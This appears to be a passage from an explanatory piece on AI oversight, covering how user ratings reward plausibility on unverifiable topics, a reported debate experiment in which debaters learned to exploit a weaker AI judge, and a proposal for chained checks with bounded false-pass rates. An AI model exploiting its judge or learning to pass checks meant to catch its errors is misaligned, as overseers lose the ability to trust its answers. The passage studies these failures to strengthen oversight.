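A track record is hard to fake where people check it, because the model has to be right. But people learn the outcome only for some subjects. If a model's advice on cooking and computer repairs is good, its users will notice, and they may then trust what it writes about the long-term wear of batteries, where few of them will ever learn whether it was right. Training on their ratings would reward accuracy about cooking and computer repairs but only plausibility about batteries.

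Researchers have also begun to train models through debate. According to Carro and colleagues, rewarding debaters for persuading a weaker AI judge improved accuracy on mathematical problems in one experiment, but the debaters also learned to exploit the judge. In another, training through debate led to less of this exploitation than ordinary training on an AI's ratings. Having an opponent therefore makes a judge harder to fool, but it does not make the judge reliable.

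*Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* proposes another way to limit the adviser's influence. The person accepts a claim only if it passes a series of checks, each with a known maximum rate of passing false claims. If that maximum is 20 percent and three checks are independent, a false claim passes all three at most 0.8 percent of the time. A non-expert would need checks they can do themselves, such as finding the Hamburg laboratory's published report. The maximums would also have to hold for the current model, since training could teach it to pass a check that used to catch its mistakes.
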